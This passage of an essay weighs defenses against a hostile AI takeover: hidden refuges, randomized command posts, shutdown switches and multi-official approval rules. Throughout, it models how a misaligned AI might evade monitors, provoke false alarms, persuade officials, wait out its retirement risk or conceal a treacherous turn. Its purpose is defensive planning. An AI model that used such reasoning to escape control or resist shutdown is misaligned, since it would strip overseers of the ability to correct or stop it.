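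A wider comparison suggests that islands had an advantage during Covid-19. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied 193 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021. Islands had 65 more deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while non-islands had 194 more. Longer border closures went with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. In the 19 islands with data, this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for government corruption. Competent government may explain part of the islands' success. The researchers found no consistent effect of border closures on economic growth.

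Baum and Adams think these cases give only limited support to refuges in general. China and Western Australia closed their borders after the threat had appeared, and COVID-19 never threatened civilization. An AI that designed a pathogen would also know how quarantine works. A seven-day quarantine catches a disease that becomes detectable within a week but would miss one that stays hidden for a month. The attacker might also persuade people on several islands to release the pathogen at the same time, in which case closed borders would not keep it out.

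### Whether an attacker would bother with remote people

Beckstead puts runaway AI in the overkill group because powerful hostile forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Many participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and skilled forecasters debated the chance of human extinction, disagreed. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on AISafety.info, quotes one participant's view that killing enough people to meet that definition "is incredibly difficult". Many people live in harsh and remote places, where a nuclear or biological attack might miss them. An AI might then leave them alone because they posed no threat.

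According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and left the rest unable to support themselves or have children. An attacker therefore would not have to kill every person directly, but would still have to attack every environment, which is difficult.

Turchin and Green also think that hunting small groups might not be worth the effort for a hostile AI, though they add that its calculation could change. Their own history of Kerguelen, one of the most remote places on Earth, shows that isolation does not always prevent a search. German forces used remote islands as secret bases in the Second World War, and the Allies, while still fighting the war, sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether any Germans were hiding there.

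AISafety.info argues that remote people would die even if the attacker did not hunt them. A misaligned superintelligence in control of the world could expand its industry exponentially. It might cover the land with power stations and factories, heat the planet with their waste heat, or block sunlight to capture the energy. People survive disasters that pass and leave the world habitable, but an industrial system that kept growing would do neither.

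By a rough estimate, heat alone could quickly become a problem. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an attacker's industry starts at 20 terawatts, doubles every year and runs on fusion, which adds heat to the planet. After about nine years, its waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight and raise the average surface temperature by about 7 °C. In less than 13 years, it would equal all of the absorbed sunlight and raise the temperature by about 54 °C. These figures assume that the Earth's absolute temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed. If the industry doubled every 20 years instead, its waste heat would take about 250 years to match the absorbed sunlight.

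The forecasters could therefore be right about the first few years of a takeover, and AISafety.info could be right about what follows. Much depends on how fast the attacker's industry can grow and whether most of that growth happens on Earth. AISafety.info also says that people might survive if the attacker fails partway or cares about them even a little.

### Searching for refuges

An attacker that does look for survivors changes the value of having many refuges. Suppose there are 100, and each has a 5 percent chance of surviving a hazard that does not search, such as a pandemic. The chance that at least one survives is

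1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent,

provided that the refuges succeed or fail independently. Now suppose that the first attack destroys none of them, but a searching attacker finds each one with 99 percent probability per decade. The chance that at least one is still hidden is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, after one decade. After two decades each refuge has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of remaining hidden, and the chance that any of them does is about 1 percent.

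The last column of the table combines the two dangers, so that each refuge must survive the first attack and then stay hidden.

| Time since the attack | At least one left, if all 100 survive the attack | At least one left, if each has a 5% chance of surviving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 99.4% |
| 5 years | more than 99.9% | 39% |
| 10 years | 63% | 5% |
| 20 years | 1% | 0.05% |

Building more refuges helps little. With 200 instead of 100, the 63 percent chance that at least one survives would hold for about 11 and a half years instead of ten. If the attacker found only half of the refuges per decade, the same chance would hold for about 66 years with 100 refuges. A planner with money for either more refuges or better concealment should usually choose concealment.

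Anything people build now is hard to hide, because contractors send invoices, crews receive wages, and somebody delivers the food. If one government office holds a list of the sites, an attacker that reads it learns every location, and the calculation above no longer applies. Uncontacted peoples have no contractors, payrolls or suppliers to reveal them, though satellites can see their clearings and houses.

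### Mars

Elon Musk has proposed a self-sustaining settlement on Mars as a backup for humanity. It would be well protected from an ordinary pandemic, because the journey takes months and most infections would become apparent on the way. Turchin and Green note that adequate shelters on Earth would protect people against most of the same catastrophes. The exceptions they list include a very large asteroid impact and irreversible extreme warming.

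They suggest building the settlement first on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where a small seasonal station already simulates life on Mars. If people cannot build a self-sustaining base there, where they can breathe the air, they certainly cannot build one on Mars. Baum and colleagues think refuge builders could offset the high cost of a space refuge by adding it to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

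A Martian settlement would be a poor hiding place from an AI. Everyone would know where it was, and its inhabitants would depend on machines for air. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive, so malicious software could get there long before any person could. The settlers would have to cut off communications with Earth as soon as they suspected an attack, then live without software updates, spare parts or advice from Earth. Even that would not stop an attacker that could build rockets and send robots, which don't need air and so would be better suited to Mars than people are.

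### Life inside, and what it costs

A refuge can also fail from within. Turchin and Green's list of islands includes Pitcairn in the Pacific, where an earlier population had died out. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with about a dozen Polynesian women and six Polynesian men. Within ten years, violence, drink and illness had left only one of the men alive. But the women and children survived, and by 1856 the island had almost 200 people. A group with fewer women or a worse harvest might not have survived the same social collapse.

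Better planning does not remove the problem. In 1991 eight volunteers sealed themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona designed to supply its own air and food. They split into two hostile groups. Oxygen also fell so low that the managers had to pump more in, which nobody could do for a real refuge after a catastrophe. Baum and colleagues include pleasantness among the qualities a refuge should have, partly because a refuge people want to live in is easier to keep occupied. Crews could rotate every year or two, but each changeover could bring in an infection or reveal the location.

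Keeping refuges occupied may cost more than building them. If 100 refuges each had 100 residents, and each resident cost $100,000 a year in wages and supplies, the bill would be $1 billion a year. If each year there were a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe in which those refuges saved humanity, the world would spend, on average, $100 trillion for each time they did so. That is $10 billion for each of the 10,000 people inside, but only $12,500 per person if we count the survivors' descendants and they eventually number 8 billion. Whether refuges look worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how much weight people give to future generations, as Beckstead also observes.

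Turchin and Green suggest cheaper steps, such as storing seeds, books and data on islands where people already live, or selling places in a refuge. But a buyer who flies in with his family during a pandemic could infect the crew. To prepare for unknown attacks, a government could also leave isolated peoples alone and protect their land, which costs little and is worth doing for those peoples' own sake.

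### Survival without recovery

A refuge can keep its people alive without giving them a way to rebuild civilization. Hanson argued that 100 people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Such a small group might have to hunt and gather until its numbers grew, so he suggested filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they already use. Beckstead adds that technologically advanced societies may have needed a rare combination of culture and circumstances to arise, so survivors might never build another. Turchin and Green worry that people on the mainland would live by looting the remains of the old civilization and forget how to make anything, so they prefer islands large enough to keep universities running.

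Recovery is riskier if the attacker is still there. On the forecasters' argument, an AI might ignore remote people only until they started rebuilding. Survivors would then have to stay few and poor to stay alive, because building something like a power station might get them noticed. Gruetzemacher would still count that outcome as a loss of control. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction could call it a success, but it would be worth much less to someone who values humanity's future for what people might achieve.

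Refuges offer a real chance of recovery if the attacker does not last long. An AI that killed most people while it still relied on them for maintenance might stop running within a few years as its parts failed. Turchin and Green describe a smaller case in which a drone army attacks people indiscriminately until it runs out of fuel, batteries or ammunition, and people on islands without robots survive. If an attacker lasted five years, the table gives a 39 percent chance that at least one refuge would outlast it, even after a devastating first attack.

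The people inside would have to decide when to come out. A radio announcement that the danger had passed could come from the attacker. They could look for signs that are harder to fake, such as months without aircraft, satellites that no longer correct their orbits, or a scout who returns safely from the nearest town. A scout could also lead the attacker back to the refuge, so a group with enough food might reasonably wait for years.

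## Whether the plan survives an attacker who has read it

AI companies train their models on public text, which includes draft laws, disaster plans and research papers about how to stop an AI. A misaligned system would probably have read about most of the defenses described so far before anyone tried to use them. Some people conclude that the defenses are futile, because a planner better than any human would disable them before anyone knew there was an enemy.

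### The case for futility

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines researchers testing a promising AI in an isolated environment. After years of using automated cars and military robots, people have learned that smarter machines cause fewer accidents. The AI also behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning or provocation. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. While weak, an AI that is biding its time would behave like one that shares its makers' aims, so the researchers cannot tell from good behavior which one they have.

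An AI can turn on people without having planned to from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for years it does this by being useful. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier, and it conceals the idea until nobody can stop it.

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to the off switch. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, they write that by the time operators noticed an escape, the AI might be running in the data center of a state that refused to turn it off, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. It would know both its own weak points and people's better than people do. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they conclude that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists.

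*The Rational King*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that if such a system already existed and was waiting, the world would look exactly as it does now. The argument is therefore hard to refute, but a quiet year is also no evidence for it.

For the argument to succeed, the attacker must know the defenses and be able to defeat them unnoticed. If it cannot win yet, it must also gain by waiting.

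### What the attacker would know

A defender should assume that the attacker knows the plan. Cipher designers have done so since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key has to be secret, and its users must be able to change it easily. An enemy who steals a cipher machine learns how it scrambles messages but can't read them without the key, and an army that loses its key can issue a new one.

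Planners can test fallback defenses with Kerckhoffs's principle by asking what would have to stay secret and how long it would take to replace that secret if it leaked.

| Defense | What the attacker may know | What must stay secret | Time to replace a leaked secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated power switches | Everything | Nothing | None needed |
| Verified shutdown orders | The procedure | The codes | Days, if couriers carry new ones |
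| Alarm for abnormal purchases | Which records analysts watch | The exact limit | Minutes |
| Command posts that move | All the possible sites | Which ones are in use | Days |
| Hidden refuge | That refuges exist | The location | Years, since people must build another |

Secrets that nobody can change, such as the location of a refuge, are the least reliable, because one leak exposes them for good. If 100 people know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance per year of giving it away, the chance that it leaks is about 63 percent within one year and 99 percent within five. If officials replaced the secret every month, the attacker would have the current version only about 4 percent of the time.

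Defenses that still work after an attacker has read about them rely on the kind of physical limit discussed earlier. If a switch can only be moved by hand, an attacker who knows about it cannot move it with software. The switch's owners still have to guard it and resist the temptation to add a remote control.

An attacker can also read the plan without learning whether it would work. Nobody can say how many data centers would obey a shutdown order until someone holds a drill. Defenders can hold one openly, while the attacker would have to rehearse in secret or rely on an estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that a superintelligence would find flaws its opponents had missed, especially in software it can copy and study, but it would probably have more trouble learning about physical faults, such as a rusted valve.

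### Choosing at random

Secrecy works best when it protects something small that changes often. A government might have ten sites suitable for an emergency command post but only enough staff for three posts. If the posts are always at the same three sites, an attacker who has read the plan and can strike six sites can destroy them all.

If the government draws the three sites at random, the attacker has to guess. There are 120 ways to choose three sites from ten, and in 20 of them all three are among the six that the attacker strikes. The chance that at least one post survives is

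1 − 20/120 ≈ 83 percent.

An attacker that knows the ten sites, the number of posts and the odds does not improve its chances unless it also sees at least part of the draw.

| Posts whose location leaks | Chance that at least one post survives |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| One | 72% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 0% |

The government should use dice, not a networked computer, to assign crews to sites. The crews' travel to their new posts could reveal which sites are occupied, so the empty sites need similar traffic.

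Game theorists call a random plan of this kind a mixed strategy. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes the basic idea as varying where defenses stand so that no place is reliably open to attack. Police at Los Angeles airport have used a program called ARMOR to place checkpoints and dog patrols this way, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used one called IRIS to assign marshals to flights. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) explains that both programs model security as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a set of odds and the attacker studies them before choosing a target.

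Committing in public can be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a leader chooses between a and b, and a follower chooses between c and d.

| Leader's choice | Follower chooses c | Follower chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 point each | Leader 3, follower 0 |
| b | 0 points each | Leader 2, follower 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns one point more from a than from b. A follower who can't see the leader's choice therefore expects a and answers with c, and each gets one point. But if the leader promises to toss a coin between a and b, and the follower believes it, c and d are equally good for the follower. The leader then averages 2.5 points if the follower picks d, and choosing b slightly more than half the time would make d the follower's better choice. The leader gains because committing to sometimes play b, which it would otherwise avoid, changes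 the follower's incentives.

The attacker has to believe the defender's promise. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the standard reason to expect this in security work. Guards patrol every day, so an attacker who watches can learn the odds of meeting a patrol, and the defender gains a reputation for keeping to those odds. No government will shut down its data centers every day to build such a reputation. The nearest substitutes are regular drills and the prompt isolation of individual suspect systems.

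A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker is watching. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, this doesn't matter in a broad class of security games, because the best odds to announce for guarding each target are also best against an attacker who can't see them. The result assumes that guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it, and that the attacker strikes only one target. When the attacker could strike several, the best odds to announce were often not the best against an attacker who wasn't watching.

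An AI with many copies could strike many places at once, so publishing the odds might sometimes hurt the defender. The ten command sites are a simple case because they are interchangeable, so an even draw is best whether or not the attacker knows about it. Calculating odds for unequal targets also requires knowing what the attacker values. Perhaps nobody will know that about a misaligned AI, so planners would do better to limit their own worst loss.

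*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies an attacker who sees part of the defender's random assignment of guards. In one example, the defender has two guards for four targets, and the scores are set so that the defender's best random plan averages 0 when nothing leaks. The attacker then sees whether target 1 has a guard.

- If the guards always move as a pair, covering either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, the glimpse reveals everything and the defender's average falls to −4/3.
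- A plan that mixes all the possible pairs, while guarding each target as often as before, averages −8/9.
- The best plan averages −1/3. It always guards target 1 and moves only the other guard at random, so the glimpse reveals nothing.

A defender can copy the best plan by permanently protecting the places the attacker is most likely to be watching and randomizing protection among the places the attacker probably can't see. Xu and colleagues also proved that finding the best plan is computationally hard in general, though it is manageable when only a few targets can leak.

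### A plan with many steps

An attacker that wants to disable every defense before revealing itself might have to obtain computing outside its developer's control, find human helpers, disable the alarms, disable the shutdown equipment and prepare a weapon. If each of these five steps has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, and the chances are independent, all five go unnoticed only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

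| Chance that each step goes unnoticed | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with the people who want to prepare is about how often defenders would notice each step of an attack. If they notice a step only 1 percent of the time, a twenty-step plan still has about an 82 percent chance of going unnoticed. To bring a five-step plan down to a 10 percent chance of success, defenders would have to notice each step more than a third of the time.

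Multiplying the chances of success at each step also overstates the defender's safety for two other reasons. An attacker with one very good method of hiding could use it at every step, so the steps would succeed or fail together. The attacker would also choose the shortest and safest plan it could think of, whereas people tend to count the steps in the plan they happened to imagine.

Defenders can notice an attack without stopping it, as OpenAI's slow response before the Hugging Face break-in showed. If they act on only one in three of the signs they notice, the five-step plan with a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed at each step succeeds 84 percent of the time instead of 59. Acting on more of the signs defenders already notice may therefore help as much as better detectors.

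### Whether waiting pays

A patient attacker might wait until it is in the table's bottom row. How long it can afford to wait depends on what might happen to it in the meantime. Let p₀ be its chance of winning now, p₁ its chance in a year, and h the chance that its developer retires it before then. It does better to wait if

(1 − h) × p₁ > p₀.

Suppose an AI model has a 40 percent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 60 percent chance if it attacks in a year. If the risk of being retired before then is 25 percent, waiting gives it a 45 percent chance overall, so it waits. If the risk is 40 percent, waiting gives it only a 36 percent chance, so it attacks now. Retiring models faster therefore lowers the attacker's chance of winning from 45 to 40 percent, but no further. Only defenses that make an immediate attack harder can lower it below that.

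Gruetzemacher expects a system that knows it will soon be replaced to take significant risks, especially if the replacement is better aligned. That expectation holds only if the attacker cares which system comes next. Bostrom points out that an AI might accept its own termination if it calculated that its makers would give the next design similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that gave the engineers a false insight and more confidence in its successor. The prospect of replacement would not push such a system to act sooner.

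Waiting also gives defenders time. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin criticizes the AI takeover scenario in *AI 2027* because the attacker's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He finds this inconsistent with the scenario's own forecast of cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, since a world with such medicine should also have much better protection against engineered diseases.

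Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would build the protection in time. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began to encourage them. He had not yet read Buterin's essay and was responding to the general hope that defense keeps pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, favors defenses that "armor the sheep" over those that hunt down all the wolves. Most preservation measures are of the first kind, since stored food and hand pumps protect people without anyone having to find the attacker.

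An attacker may also misjudge its chances. People start wars they would have done better to postpone, and the AI systems that attack first will tend to be those that most overrate their chances. If 20 separately developed systems each had a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that they could win, the chance of at least one premature attack within a year would be 64 percent. An attacker that had waited would then face people who had already seen an attack.

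Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might cause a disaster of that kind but doubt that people would learn the right lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a disease, companies might argue that they should hurry to build a better AI to fight diseases. After COVID-19, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely as before, even though many experts thought the virus might have leaked from a laboratory. The response to the Hugging Face attack supports both views, since members of Congress quickly introduced the AI Kill Switch Act but Congress had not passed it four months later.

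### Deterrence, or a lesson in patience

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience deters a misaligned AI by making a takeover harder to plan and its outcome less certain. He adds that the threat of containment has to be credible, and an attacker that has read estimates of how many people a shutdown would kill might doubt that leaders would order one.

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, failing at 0, and continuing to cooperate at 30. It will attack only if its chance of winning exceeds 30 percent. If preparations cut that chance from 50 to 20 percent, it will keep cooperating. But if its abilities grow while the defenses stay the same, the chance will eventually pass 30 percent again. On these assumptions, resilience gives the AI a reason to wait, and deterrence lasts only as long as people keep improving the defenses. Some years of delay would still be worth having if people used them to examine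 or replace the AI.

If the value of cooperation rose to 60, the AI would need twice the chance of winning before it attacked. Deterrence fails against a system that gets nothing from cooperating, because any chance of winning is then an improvement.

Deterring an AI also differs from deterring a rival state, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that their threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither could trust its information about the other's progress enough to start a war over it. A government that threatens to switch off machines on its own soil avoids both problems, although it still has to know that something is wrong.

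### Provoked false alarms

An attacker that understands the alarms could set them off, hoping that tired managers will make the detector less sensitive. It might even want to cause a needless shutdown, because people would die and trust would fall.

Provoked alarms are also evidence of an attack, however, so provocation works best on defenders who record every unexplained alarm as a malfunction. If investigators find a fault behind nine in ten ordinary false alarms but only three in ten provoked ones, a provoked alarm is seven times as likely to go unexplained (70 percent against 10 percent). Three unexplained alarms in a row then multiply the odds of an attack by 7³ = 343. This raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 0.3 percent, above the threshold of 1 in 800 in the earlier shutdown example.

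An attacker could try to plant a plausible fault behind each alarm, but that takes more work and gives investigators something to examine. They should therefore log which alarms have a proven cause and have someone outside the team review the rest.

Responses that use few resources also limit what an attacker can achieve by provoking defenders, because defenders can repeat them at every alarm. If the attacker is setting off alarms to learn how defenders react, the defenders can vary some of their reaction at random. Requiring evidence from a separate source before taking more severe measures keeps one compromised alarm from triggering them.

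### The people who hold the switch

An attacker that cannot disable the equipment might try to persuade its operators not to use it. AI Impacts notes that an AI still dependent on human labor would need all the relevant workers to cooperate, which seems much harder than persuading a small, selected group. But the officials who can order a shutdown are a small group. The Spectator reports that in Yudkowsky's 2002 role-play, the gatekeepers knew the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had two hours to persuade them and nothing of value to offer. At least two let it out anyway, though they were volunteers in a game, with no country at stake and no colleagues to consult.

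Requiring several people to agree makes a lock more secure, because an intruder has to win over all of them. The same requirement makes a stop button easier to defeat, since the attacker needs only one person to hesitate. The table assumes that five officials can order a shutdown. During a real attack, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of talking each of them out of it. When there is no attack, each has a 1 percent chance of approving a false order. These chances are independent.

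| Officials who must agree to a shutdown | Chance that the attacker prevents a needed one | Chance that a false order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 3% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 19% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 50% | 0.001% |
| All five | 97% | Practically zero |

A government could let any one of five officials isolate a suspect system and require two for a larger shutdown. Restarting should require all five, so that an attacker has to persuade every one of them, though this could delay a legitimate restart.

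Designers can also make shutdown the default. Under Buterin's signature scheme, the chips stop unless officials renew their permission each week, so an attacker must win over all three signing bodies every week to keep running. If it had an independent 10 percent chance with each body each week, it would succeed two weeks in a row only 1 time in a million. Gruetzemacher applies the same idea to automatic cut-offs, which he thinks should disconnect the system if they are themselves compromised.

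### Growing dependence

An attacker can also weaken the plan by being useful. *The Rational King* describes a world that runs more smoothly each year and becomes "a little harder to turn off". Hospitals, banks and utilities would adopt the attacker's services because they work, and former staff would lose their skills. None of this would set off an alarm, because every contract and purchase would be genuine.

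This effect raises the action threshold. In the earlier example, a shutdown killed 1 million people and was worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeded 1 in 800. If growing dependence raised the shutdown's death toll by 30 percent a year, the toll would reach almost 14 million after ten years, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 58. Leaders would need evidence 14 times as strong to justify the same order, even though the attacker had done nothing hostile.

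A well-behaved AI would also make people dependent on it, so dependence does not prove that anyone is plotting. Gruetzemacher calls the accidental version slow capture, in which institutions lose control over years as people's skills and means of oversight decay. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People can hand over a lot of work and still keep the right to decide, a way to replace the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

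Planners can use regular drills to check how fast the harm from an AI shutdown is growing. A hospital, for example, could work one day each quarter without its AI tools and record what failed. If a service fails badly in the drill, its managers could keep more trained staff or postpone further automation. Companies would resist paying for this, since each loses money by keeping staff it seldom needs while most of the benefit goes to others. The law would probably have to require these measures.

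### What to publish

A defense can't deter attackers who don't know about it. A secret defense also gets less testing, because outsiders can't report its faults, and the staff of hundreds of data centers and power stations can't rehearse a plan they haven't seen. Officials could also misuse secret powers without anyone noticing.

However, publishing everything would save the attacker a lot of work. With a list of the sites that failed the last drill, for example, it would know where to begin. Researchers who find a software flaw usually give the manufacturer time to fix it before they describe it publicly. Drill organizers could likewise publish overall success rates at once and individual weaknesses only after someone has fixed them.

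Kerckhoffs's principle, applied to the whole plan, would have governments publish who may order a shutdown, how the equipment works and how often it passes its tests. They would keep secret the codes, the current selection of command posts and the exact limits that trigger alarms, and change all of them often. Weaknesses that nobody can repair and sites that nobody can move are more difficult. Governments have to keep these secret for as long as they can, but plan as if the attacker will eventually find out.

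### When each side would be right

Yudkowsky and Soares would be right if three conditions held. First, the attacker would have to be so capable that almost none of its steps attracts notice. Second, it would have to be strong enough to win at once or free to wait. It can wait if no rival system might act first and its makers are unlikely to replace it with a system that has different goals. Third, the defenses would have to depend on software that the attacker can reach, or on people who can no longer manage without the attacker's help.

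Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the book's fatalism because a superintelligence must still obey the laws of physics. They would be right if some of the shutdown equipment really worked only by hand, enough people were willing to use it, and the attacker's mistakes, need for resources or deadline made it detectable for long enough to matter. A system that never seeks power would not test the plan, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a capable AI would not necessarily do so.

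A planner can act without knowing which conditions will hold. If there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker would defeat any shutdown, and a shutdown would otherwise work half the time, it has a 5 percent chance of success overall. The threshold for using it then rises from 1 in 800 to 1 in 400. The switch would be worthless only if the attacker were almost certain to defeat it. Whether the attacker is that likely to succeed depends mostly on how far ahead of its makers the AI is when it turns against them, which the people who maintain switches and hold drills cannot control.
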